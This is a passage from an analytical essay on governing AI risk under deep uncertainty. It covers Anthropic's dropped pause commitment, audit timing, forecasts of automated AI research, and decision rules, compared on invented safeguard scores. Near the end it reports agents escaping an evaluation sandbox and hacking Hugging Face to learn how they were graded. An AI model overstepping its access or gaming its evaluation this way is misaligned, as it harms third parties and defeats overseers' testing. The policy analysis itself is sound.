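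Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), puts more weight on other difficulties. Capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. The company had also hoped to work with governments on protections too demanding for one developer alone, but governments had moved slowly.

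Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the competitive argument more explicitly, saying that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weak protections carried on. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The promise therefore lapsed before competition had tested it. For a government monitoring the promise, a change in the company's written policy would have been a better signpost than whether Anthropic honoured a pause.

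Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against less careful rivals, though the company says it would still strongly consider pausing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Whether or not they are right, a safeguard that depended on the original promise would have lost that basis in under two and a half years.

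### Audits that begin in 2028

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Audits can't prevent a disaster that happens before they start, so this safeguard assumes that none will happen before then.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now doubts this. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the group member who expected this soonest had given it only even odds of happening before 2029. The forecast changed after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that perhaps 80% of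 the speed-up was due to AI.

That evidence is uncertain. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's main estimate was that scores on a set of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty. METR called the 80% a guess, and its public report left out the evidence that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Forecasts of this kind also change. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had moved from a forecast of about 2027 to one of about 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, automating software engineering, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written earlier in 2026, put the chance of AI fully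 automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

Lawmakers could not sensibly move the start of the audits every time a forecaster had second thoughts. But they don't need to know which forecast is right to see that the assumption is vulnerable, since even a 30% chance is enough for that. The following table sets out one way to analyse both safeguards:

| Safeguard | Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
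|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises to pause | The promises survive competition | A company weakens its published policy | Bind all the leading developers to the same rule | Give a regulator the power and staff to order a pause |
| Independent audits from 2028 | The most dangerous systems arrive after audits begin | AI does a fast-growing share of AI research | Slow development until audits are running | Train auditors and run trial audits in 2027 |

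The shaping actions are costly and would revive the dispute between skeptics and concerned experts. The hedge for audits is much cheaper, but it has to start before a signpost appears. METR took 11 weeks to investigate one company, with access to internal data and staff. A state that began recruiting auditors only after AI had visibly taken over AI research would probably be too late.

### Why a signpost should not be an automatic trip wire

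*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI forecasting for RAND, proposes two triggers for revising plans that assume advanced AI is a long way off. The first is AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and the second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

AI has probably reached the software trigger for projects whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research reports that AI systems can often do massive software tasks of this kind. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 they would succeed half the time on those that take a person years. The same can't be said of projects that need new ideas or whose success is a matter of judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also point out that nobody knows what length of task would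 correspond to AI replacing software engineers, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up those engineers.

The research trigger is harder to check. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues judged that people still directed AI research and came up with the new hypotheses, although AI tools were reportedly making researchers much more productive. METR's more recent figure of 80% is AI's share of the speed-up, not its share of the research. The most informative data, such as companies' internal records of who or what wrote their code, are not public.

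Sarma and colleagues would use such indicators to organise a continuing assessment, and they warn against treating them as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

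The history is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments had not promised to act when an AI passed an examination. Anthropic had made a promise, and its record is mixed. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost. It says it has taken such precautions even when unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. But before its models reached levels at which pausing might have been very expensive, it gave up its commitment to pause. Automatic responses may therefore work for inexpensive safeguards but fail for those on which skeptics and concerned experts disagree.

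The ambiguity remains even with a numerical threshold. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Roughly, one way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below 2.

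A panel could ask for a weaker rule than a trip wire, one that requires a named body to meet within a month of a signpost appearing and to publish its reasons if it decides not to act. The panel would still have to say what should happen when it is unclear whether the signpost has appeared. People who assign a higher probability to catastrophe will want the body to act when in doubt, while those who assign a lower one will want it to wait.

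### What lay participants can contribute

Dewar and colleagues want people who know an organisation well to find the assumptions in its plans, but consider outsiders almost better at naming changes that could overturn those assumptions. Dewar adds that planners should show their list to newcomers and say that it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. Newcomers then often add something that seems obvious to them, and this has revealed some of the most critical hidden assumptions.

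Members of a citizen panel could do this well for assumptions about institutions and people. A nurse may know from experience what happens to incident reporting when a report can get a colleague fired. Someone who has worked for a local council may doubt that a regulator can keep its inspectors when AI companies pay several times as much. Panel members can also judge which hedges are acceptable, since technical knowledge does not settle questions such as whether protection against a dangerous AI system justifies giving a minister emergency powers to halt development.

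Panel members cannot judge whether METR measured the speed-up correctly, or how much warning a dangerous system would give. They are also unlikely to notice technical assumptions, such as that a model behaves the same way in use as in testing. Experts have to supply these, and a panel that hears from only one camp may never learn of an assumption that the other camp considers decisive.

Group model building is one way to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Participants work with a facilitator to diagram how they think a system works, with arrows showing what affects what. For AI, they might draw an arrow from competition to shorter safety testing, and another back to competition, because each early release puts pressure on rivals. A second loop might run from shorter testing to accidents, then to public anger, then to rules that lengthen testing. The diagram would show that a voluntary promise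 to pause has to withstand the competitive pressure in the first loop, and that the second loop starts to help only after an accident.

A Radboud University thesis, *A Participative Decision-Making Approach for Deep Uncertain Future* (2022), combined this technique with assumption-based planning in two sessions for an organisation's own stakeholders. The participants produced and agreed on several shaping and hedging actions. According to the thesis, facilitators must check carefully that participants understand each step, and an organisation needs outsiders to counter the biases its members share. Citizens would bring that outside view but would probably need more than two sessions, since they would have to learn about AI as well as the method.

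## A worked comparison of three AI safeguards

A panel choosing between safeguards needs a rule for comparing them. Several rules work without probabilities, but they can lead to different choices from the same table of results. The example below and its scores are invented.

The panel considers three futures. In the slow future (F1), AI progress is slow. In the manageable future (F2), progress is fast, but ordinary precautions can deal with the hazards. In the severe future (F3), progress is fast and people struggle to keep AI systems under control.

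The panel is choosing among three safeguards. Light rules make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Required testing adds outside tests before release and a regulator that can stop a model. A long pause halts the training of more capable models for several years. Each score out of 100 combines everything the panel cares about, including the benefits of AI, the harm it does and the cost of the safeguard.

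| Safeguard | Slow (F1) | Manageable (F2) | Severe (F3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Required testing | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Long pause | 45 | 50 | 80 |

Testing delays some useful products in the slow future, prevents some accidents in the manageable one, and catches some of the dangerous models in the severe one. The pause means losing years of benefits, which is not worthwhile unless the hazards are severe.

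The pause's score of 80 assumes that rival developers also stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leading AI developer and a follower. It puts the probability of a global catastrophe at 80% if both race, 6.7% if both observe a 24-month pause, and 29% if only the leader pauses. If full-speed AI development takes twice as long, the figures become 87%, 26% and 49%. A panel that doubts rival developers would comply should therefore lower the pause's score or split the severe future into one where they comply and one where they don't.

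### The best worst case and the smallest regret

The most cautious rule, which decision theorists call maximin, picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0 for light rules, 40 for testing and 45 for the pause, so maximin selects the pause. This choice compares the pause in the slow future with testing in the severe one and ignores the rest of the table. If rivals ignored the pause and it scored only 35 in the severe future, maximin would select testing.

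Minimax regret instead selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The best scores in the three futures are 90, 75 and 80, which gives these regrets:

| Safeguard | Slow (F1) | Manageable (F2) | Severe (F3) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Required testing | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Long pause | 45 | 25 | 0 | 45 |

Testing has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule selects it. The pause has a larger maximum regret because it would give up benefits in the slow future, where light rules would have scored 90.

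*Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, describes both rules as very risk-averse because each judges a policy by a single worst future. It suggests using regret when people also worry about spending too much, such as when a city might build expensive water works it won't need.

As Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) point out in *Tough enough?*, however, adding an option can change which of the existing options wins on regret. Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban on advanced AI, which scores 5 in the slow and manageable futures and 90 in the severe one. The ban's largest regret is 85, so it cannot win. But it raises the best score in the severe future to 90, which increases testing's regret there from 40 to 50. The pause's largest regret is still 45, so the pause now wins. A supporter of the pause could therefore change the result by proposing the ban, even if nobody wants it.

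### Counting the futures in which a policy passes

The panel can also set a pass mark and count the futures in which each policy reaches it.

| Pass mark | Light rules pass in | Required testing passes in | Long pause passes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 futures | 3 futures | 3 futures |
| 45 | 2 futures | 2 futures | 3 futures |
| 50 | 2 futures | 2 futures | 2 futures |

With a pass mark of 40, testing and the pause both pass everywhere. At 45 only the pause does, and at 50 none of the safeguards does. Few people could explain why 45 is good enough and 40 is not, yet the choice between them decides whether testing ties with the pause or loses to it. Anyone who has seen the scores can choose a pass mark that favours their preferred policy, which is a good reason to set the mark beforehand.

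At a pass mark of 85, light rules wins despite having by far the worst result in the severe future, because no other policy reaches 85 in any future. A very high pass mark can therefore favour a risky policy, although McPhail and colleagues associate such a mark with strong risk aversion.

A fixed pass mark at least avoids the trouble with the ban, since a new option cannot change whether an old one passes. Mogensen and Thorstad give another reason to prefer it where catastrophe is possible. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, people would still call the result a catastrophe. Every policy would fail a fixed pass mark, even though each would have zero regret.

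### The list of futures as a hidden weight

At a pass mark of 50, each safeguard passes in two futures out of three. Suppose an analyst splits the slow-progress future into two, one in which researchers run out of ideas and one in which computer chips are scarce. The safeguards score almost the same in both: 90, 80 and 45 in one, and perhaps 88, 79 and 46 in the other. Light rules and testing now pass in three futures out of four, and the pause in two. The pause has dropped from a tie to last place, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

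Another analyst could instead split the severe future into one where AI systems escape control and one where criminals use AI systems to make weapons. If the scores stayed roughly the same in both, the pause would pass in three of the four futures, and the other two safeguards would each pass in two.

This happens because counting gives every future the same weight. When the analyst splits slow progress in two, its share of the weight rises from a third to half. Mogensen and Thorstad note that counting the futures in which each option is acceptable gives the same ranking as assigning every future equal probability and scoring each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. A panel that counts futures is therefore using probabilities that nobody discussed, though it may believe it has avoided them.

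Splitting a future this way does not affect maximin or minimax regret, because an exact copy of a future changes neither the worst score nor the largest regret. But they do depend on which extreme futures are on the list. If a skeptic persuades the panel to drop the severe future as too speculative, maximin switches from the pause to testing (a worst score of 75, against 70 for light rules), and minimax regret switches from testing to light rules (a largest regret of 5, against 10 for testing).

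Gustafsson (2022) proves in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that no rule for choosing without probabilities can ignore duplicate futures and also satisfy four other plausible conditions. One of the four is that a policy must rank higher than another if it is at least as good in every future and better in some. Maximin violates this condition. If a cheaper form of testing scored 85, 80 and 40, maximin would rate it no higher than the original, since both have a worst score of 40. Minimax regret can violate the same condition. It also lets a new option change how two existing options compare, as happened with the ban, which violates another requirement.

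The list of futures matters more in some cases than in others. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested its effect on a standard hypothetical problem about a town that pollutes a lake. Changing the set of futures greatly changed how robust each policy appeared, but had little effect on the policies' ranking. The stable ranking is reassuring, but this is only one case study. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in airport planning, in which a fixed plan performed better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, and worse when they covered a wide range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found that the preferred reservoir designs for a river basin in Tanzania differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios was used.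 Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, cite a finding that a few extreme scenarios can lead planners to costly or risky decisions.

McPhail and colleagues explain in their work on robustness rules that rankings are stable when the same policy is better in every future. The AI example is the opposite extreme, because light rules beat the pause by 45 points in the slow future and lose to it by 80 in the severe one. A panel comparing such safeguards should expect its ranking to depend on which futures it lists.

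### Break-even probabilities

The panel can make the weights explicit by asking how probable the severe future would have to be for each safeguard to be the best choice. Let *p* be that probability, and suppose the remaining probability is split equally between the slow and manageable futures. Light rules average 80 across those two futures and score 0 in the severe one, so their expected score is 80 × (1 − *p*). The same calculation for all three gives:

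| Safeguard | Expected score | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 80 − 80*p* | below 5.9% |
| Required testing | 77.5 − 37.5*p* | between 5.9% and 42.9% |
| Long pause | 47.5 + 32.5*p* | above 42.9% |

The boundaries in the last column are the break-even probabilities. Light rules and testing break even when 80 − 80*p* = 77.5 − 37.5*p*, which gives *p* = 2.5/42.5, or 5.9%. Testing and the pause break even at *p* = 30/70, or 42.9%.

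Someone who gives the severe future a 10% chance and someone who gives it 40% can therefore both support testing. Their second choices differ (light rules for the first, the pause for the second), but they don't need to agree on the probability. This agreement cannot include someone who gives it 0.4%, because light rules are better at that probability, or someone who gives it 60%, because the pause is better.

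These figures depend on the equal split between the slow and manageable futures. If all the remaining probability went to the slow future, light rules would be best for *p* up to 20%. If less than a third went there, testing would beat light rules at any value of *p*, because testing scores higher in the manageable future. Two people who both dismiss severe hazards could disagree about testing because one expects slow progress and the other fast. But the upper boundary stays between 38% and 47% whatever the split.

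A person's catastrophe estimate should also usually be lower than their probability for the severe future, because people might survive that future if a safeguard worked. The comparisons below ignore this difference and treat published catastrophe estimates as values of *p*.

### When the severe future is far worse

On the original scale, light rules score only 90 points lower in the severe future than in the slow one. The pause scores 45 points lower than light rules in the slow future, so losing several years of progress counts as half as bad as moving from the slow future to the severe one under light rules. Many people would reject this if the severe future could include human extinction. Suppose the panel also rejects it and changes the scores in the severe future to −10,000 for light rules, −5,000 for testing and −1,000 for the pause, but leaves the other scores unchanged.

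Testing is now best only when *p* is between 0.05% and 0.74%. With the original scores, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament (0.38%) and the median AI expert (3%) would both have chosen light rules. With the new scores, the superforecaster would choose testing and the expert would choose the pause.

A general formula explains the change. It uses odds, which are *p* divided by 1 − *p*. A stricter safeguard is worth adopting when the odds of the severe future exceed this ratio:

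its extra cost in the slow and manageable futures ÷ its extra benefit in the severe future

Testing scores 2.5 points lower than light rules on average across the slow and manageable futures, and the pause scores 30 points lower than testing. In the original table, each step up in strictness gains 40 points in the severe future, so testing is best when the odds of that future are between 0.0625 (2.5 ÷ 40) and 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). With the new scores, the step to testing gains 5,000 points and the step to the pause gains 4,000, so the range becomes 0.0005 to 0.0075.

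The higher stakes moved the range down about a hundredfold but did not narrow it in relative terms. The top is 12 times the bottom in the original table and 15 times the bottom with the new scores. People whose odds differ by less than this ratio can agree on testing, provided the stakes place the range where it covers all their odds. If the stakes multiply both gains equally, no level of stakes will bring people who are further apart to agree on testing.

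The effect of the stakes on the superforecaster and the AI expert is easiest to see by multiplying both original gains of 40 points by the same number:

| Gains in the severe future multiplied by | Choice at 0.38% | Choice at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| less than 2 | Light rules | Light rules |
| 2 to 16 | Light rules | Required testing |
| 16 to 24 | Required testing | Required testing |
| 24 to 197 | Required testing | Long pause |
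| more than 197 | Long pause | Long pause |

Choosing a robust policy resolves a dispute over probabilities if and only if the same policy is best at every participant's estimate. Raising the stakes restarts the dispute if it moves a break-even probability to somewhere between those estimates, and raising them further can end it by moving the break-even probability below them all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws similar boundaries for two rival countries. Each boundary is how bad losing control of AI would have to be for a country to switch from racing to pausing, and it depends on whether the other country is also pausing.

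The two camps in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, with final medians of 0.12% and 20%, are too far apart for testing to unite them in this way. If the gains in the severe future were more than about 620 times as large as in the original table, both would choose the pause, which is the "too damn high" argument in numerical form. If the gains were less than a quarter as large, both would choose light rules. Anywhere in between, they would choose different safeguards.

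The catastrophe scores also affect the choice under rules that don't use probabilities. With the new scores, testing's largest regret rises from 40 to 4,000 while the pause's stays at 45, so minimax regret now selects the pause, as maximin does. Counting passes moves the other way. At a pass mark of 50, light rules and testing still pass in two futures, but the pause now passes in only one, because its −1,000 is a failure. Since a count of passes treats −1,000 and −10,000 as the same, the pause fell behind when the panel made the catastrophe far worse, even though it does the most to limit it.

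### Testing plus a prepared pause

A panel that cannot agree on the existing safeguards can look for a better one. One candidate is required testing plus a prepared pause. The government tests models as before, but also passes the necessary laws, trains inspectors and negotiates with other countries in advance, so that it can halt development quickly if tests reveal severe hazards. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for keeping a pause possible. When a technology is hard to reverse, restraint today preserves the option of halting later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous.

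Suppose the preparations lower the score by 2 points in the slow and manageable futures. Suppose also that in the severe future, the prepared pause works as well as the long pause three times out of four, and otherwise only as well as testing alone. On the original scale, its score in the severe future is three-quarters of 80 plus a quarter of 40, which is 70. The prepared pause therefore scores 78, 73 and 70 in the three futures.

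The new option has the best worst case (70) and the smallest maximum regret (12), and it passes in every scenario at any pass mark up to 70. It also has the highest expected score when *p* is between 6.3% and 74%, so the person who puts *p* at 60% can now agree with those who put it at 10% and 40%. Adding this option produced more agreement than any choice of decision rule did with the original three.

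The least worried member of that group, at 10%, sets the limit on cost. For that person, the new option beats plain testing only if the preparations cost less than 3.3 points, and it beats light rules only if the preparations cost less than 5.3. The person at 60% would accept up to 15 points to avoid a long pause. The person at 0.4% would still prefer light rules, because the whole package, including testing, would have to cost less than 0.3 points more than light rules, and testing alone costs 2.5.

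False alarms would use up this budget quickly. If a government halts development by mistake in the slow or manageable future, the result is roughly that of the long pause, a loss of about 30 points. Preparation already uses 2 points, so the person at 10% would go back to plain testing if the chance of a false alarm exceeded about 4%. Anthropic has had difficulty telling whether its models had crossed its own thresholds, which suggests that it would be hard to keep false alarms this rare.

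When the severe future is far worse, reliability matters more than cost. A prepared pause that works three times out of four would score −2,000 in the severe future and would be the best choice when *p* is between 0.07% and 2.7%. The superforecaster, at 0.38%, would choose it, but the AI expert, at 3%, would narrowly prefer the long pause. The expert would switch to the prepared pause if its reliability rose to 78%. The median concerned participant, at 20%, would switch only if its reliability exceeded 97%. The median skeptic, at 0.12%, would also choose the prepared pause at that level, so even these two camps could agree on a cheap and extremely reliable version.

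Both would have to believe the 97%, however, and there is little evidence for any such figure. One obstacle, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), is that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. A pause helps only as far as that research succeeds, and models already in use remain dangerous during the pause. In Gan's scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. A developer that first devotes its computing power to safety research, and then resumes development with extra safety work, cuts this to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it for the first two years. If safety research is more productive, the cheapest plan of this type starts with seven and a half months of safety work, and customers lose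 4.1%. A prepared pause would impose such losses only after an alarm, but their size depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which also determines whether a pause works or merely delays the danger.

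## Arguments over whether robustness can replace probability

In the worked comparison, the same scores led to different safeguards under different rules, so a panel that wants a robust policy has to defend its rule as well as its scores. It also has to explain why it doesn't simply use its best guess at the probabilities. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities, but still advises governments to choose the best figures they can and maximise expected value. A panel on AI could follow that advice by agreeing on a probability, say 2%, and working out which safeguard is best at that figure. Mogensen and Thorstad contrast Broome's advice with the alternative that planners recommend.

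### Robustness as a rule of choice

That alternative is called robust satisficing, which means preferring a robust policy to one that is best on a single forecast. As Mogensen and Thorstad reconstruct the case for it, a policy can be best on a panel's best guess but terrible on other probabilities that the evidence allows. A panel that settles on 0.4% and rejects every strict safeguard may have decided well if 0.4% is about right, but the decision could be disastrous if 20% is nearer the truth, and the panel had no good evidence from which it could have known this.

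The case for robust decision-making has to rest on theory because the method has no record of success to compare with that of other methods. It is new, and the policies it supports play out over decades.

Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish two versions of the rule. In the usual version, a policy is robust if its result is good enough in many futures. In the other, it is robust if its expected result is good enough under many of the probability estimates the evidence allows. Philosophers often picture these estimates as a committee in which each member holds one precise estimate. For AI, one member might put the chance of a severe future at 0.1%, another at 3% and another at 20%.

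Mogensen and Thorstad object that several existing rules for acting on the views of such a committee all let one or two members, often the most extreme, decide the matter whatever the others think. One rule permits any policy that at least one member considers best. With estimates this far apart, it would permit nearly everything. The opposite rule permits only a policy that every member considers best, and there may be none. A third rule ranks each policy by the lowest expected result that any member gives it. The intuition behind robustness, however, is that the number of members who support a policy should matter.

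If the number of members who favor each policy matters, the committee needs a way to vote. Under a rule that Martin Starr proposed in 1966, and that Lempert has cited as an inspiration, each member votes for the policy with the highest expected value by that member's estimate. This rule has the familiar defect that similar policies can split the vote. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% prefers the tax alone, so the combination wins. If someone then divides the combination into a version with generous subsidies and one with modest subsidies, and its supporters split evenly, the tax alone wins with 40%, although most members would rather have either combination. Required testing for AI could lose to a long pause in the same way if the options included one version with government testers and another with private firms.

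Approval voting avoids this by letting each member vote for every policy that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robust satisficing is best understood as approval voting by the imaginary committee. This would explain why planners look for policies that are good enough rather than best on the largest number of estimates. The usual explanation comes from Herbert Simon, who argued that people save effort by stopping once they find something acceptable. That makes sense for someone viewing flats one at a time, but much less for a panel that already has all its options in one table.

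Approval voting keeps this advantage only if the pass mark is fixed. Planners at RAND usually define "good enough" by regret, so adding an option can change which of the existing ones wins, as the permanent ban did in the worked comparison. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against spoilers matters much more, and would replace the regret-based standard with a fixed pass mark.

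Mogensen and Thorstad also raise two difficulties for their own defence. First, a policy can pass on every estimate and still be worse than an available alternative in every future. They respond by treating the pass mark as a minimum and using other grounds to choose among the policies that reach it. Second, approval voting may be better than Starr's rule without being the best way to vote, and other methods, such as having each member rank all the policies, need no pass mark. They consider this the strongest obstacle to combining robustness with "good enough", and they reach no firm verdict on the rule.

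Approval voting also ignores how strongly members feel, much as counting passes in the worked comparison ignored how bad a failure was.

### Robustness as a way to structure a decision

These problems matter less if planners don't need a rule for choosing a policy. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that decision theory usually starts from a finished table of policies, futures and results, and offers little guidance on how to build one. Methods such as robust decision-making mainly help people build that table by helping them decide which futures to distinguish and which policies to consider. Lempert and colleagues have written that their method does not determine the best strategy.

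Helgeson illustrates this with a simplified study of Boston's water supply. The study starts with the existing reservoirs and a target of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability, whereas the ordinary approach would start with a detailed forecast of the region's climate. Analysts find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the reservoirs would miss the target, which divides all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then have to estimate only the chance that the climate will be too dry, which they can do more confidently than they could predict its details.

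A panel could treat required AI testing the same way. If testing fails mainly when a regulator can't hire enough inspectors, the panel needs a forecast of whether the regulator can hire them, and people who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe may agree on that forecast.

The simplification hides differences that residents would notice, since reservoirs that are 90% reliable and reservoirs that are 30% reliable both count as failures. Scenario discovery loses more information. Helgeson describes a study of Californian water in which the algorithm found two groups of futures where the base policy tended to fail. But the policy did well enough in more than a third of the runs within each group, and a quarter of all its failures lay outside both groups.

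The boundaries between groups of futures also depend on which policy the analysts examine first. A division that shows exactly when a testing policy fails may be poor for judging a pause. Helgeson suggests repeating the exercise, starting from a different policy each time, so that participants see the problem from several sides. This is good advice, but it leaves the panel with several tables and no rule for combining them.

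On Helgeson's account, robustness and probability are compatible. A follower of Broome could use robust decision-making to find the conditions that matter, then assign probabilities to those conditions and maximise expected value.

### Whether such weak probabilities can justify restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep probabilities of extinction from AI out of public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a skeptic and argue that none of them works.

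One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers, but no earlier event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Another way is to use a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to end civilisation. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and how people will govern it.

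The remaining way to defend an estimate of a tiny risk is to cite the forecaster's record on other questions, but a good record on elections and wars is almost no evidence that someone does not exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

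These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A long tournament on rare events could therefore expose this kind of exaggeration. The more basic problem is that it wouldn't show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI.

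Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that banned the open release of powerful models could not justify the ban to the companies and researchers who build on such models. They argue that governments should instead adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible.

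This is a test of robustness, but it covers only the low end of the range of risk. A reader commenting on the essay asks why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Incident reporting would probably do some good at both ends, but the test as Narayanan and Kapoor state it does not address whether it would be enough if the risk were 20%. They also write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event and needs the kind of support they say nobody has.

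They defend the asymmetry in a note, arguing that the burden of evidence falls on advocates of restrictions because those advocates use high estimates to justify limiting people's freedom. This is a reasonable position in political philosophy, but it does not follow from uncertainty about AI. Someone who believes that a company is endangering everyone can reply that the company is using its freedom to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a related argument against philosophers who dismiss AI risk. It argues that they must either be confident that the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that is not negligible, and it considers both positions unreasonable.

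### How the argument from legitimacy has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their test more even-handed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025, they ask policymakers to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They list many policies they expect to help whatever happens, including whistleblower protection, early warning systems, adverse event reporting, and more technical expertise in government. They hope people with widely different beliefs about AI can agree on these.

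But they also recommend some policies that fail this test. If AI develops like earlier technologies, openly released models and more competition would help by making society less dependent on a few companies. They acknowledge that the same policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Licensing might help to contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power if none appears. They advise governments to promote open models and competition cautiously, with readiness to change course, and to reject policies such as licensing. No policy on open models is harmless in both futures, so this advice depends on a judgement about which future is more likely, or on the priority they give to freedom.

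Their position in 2026 has more room for degrees. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

- it restricts activity because of expected harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm;
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through an emergency order.

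The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary commitments by companies to evaluations before release fairly low on this scale, and say that such evaluations could give defenders more time to prepare. They report agreeing with the opposing camp on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. They still oppose trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation permanently, because they expect open models to match the leading ones within months, so governments would need ever harsher controls to maintain the restrictions.

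However, a sliding scale brings back the disputed estimates. If a more burdensome safeguard needs a stronger justification, somebody has to judge how strong the justification is, which depends partly on how likely and how bad the harm would be. The second feature also fits some dangers better than others. The developer is the obvious party to restrict when its own system escapes its control, but is at most indirectly responsible when a criminal uses a model to plan an attack.

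*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Incidents like this give governments a demonstrated harm to act on, so a rule on containing models under test is less precautionary than it would have been in 2024. Governments still cannot use them to calculate the chance of extinction, because nobody knows how often a small escape leads to a large one.

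### What forecasts are still good for

Defenders of forecasting reply instead that people who refuse to give numbers end up forecasting in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor write of policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which one reader may take to mean one in a million and another 1%. That difference could determine whether a costly safeguard is worth adopting.

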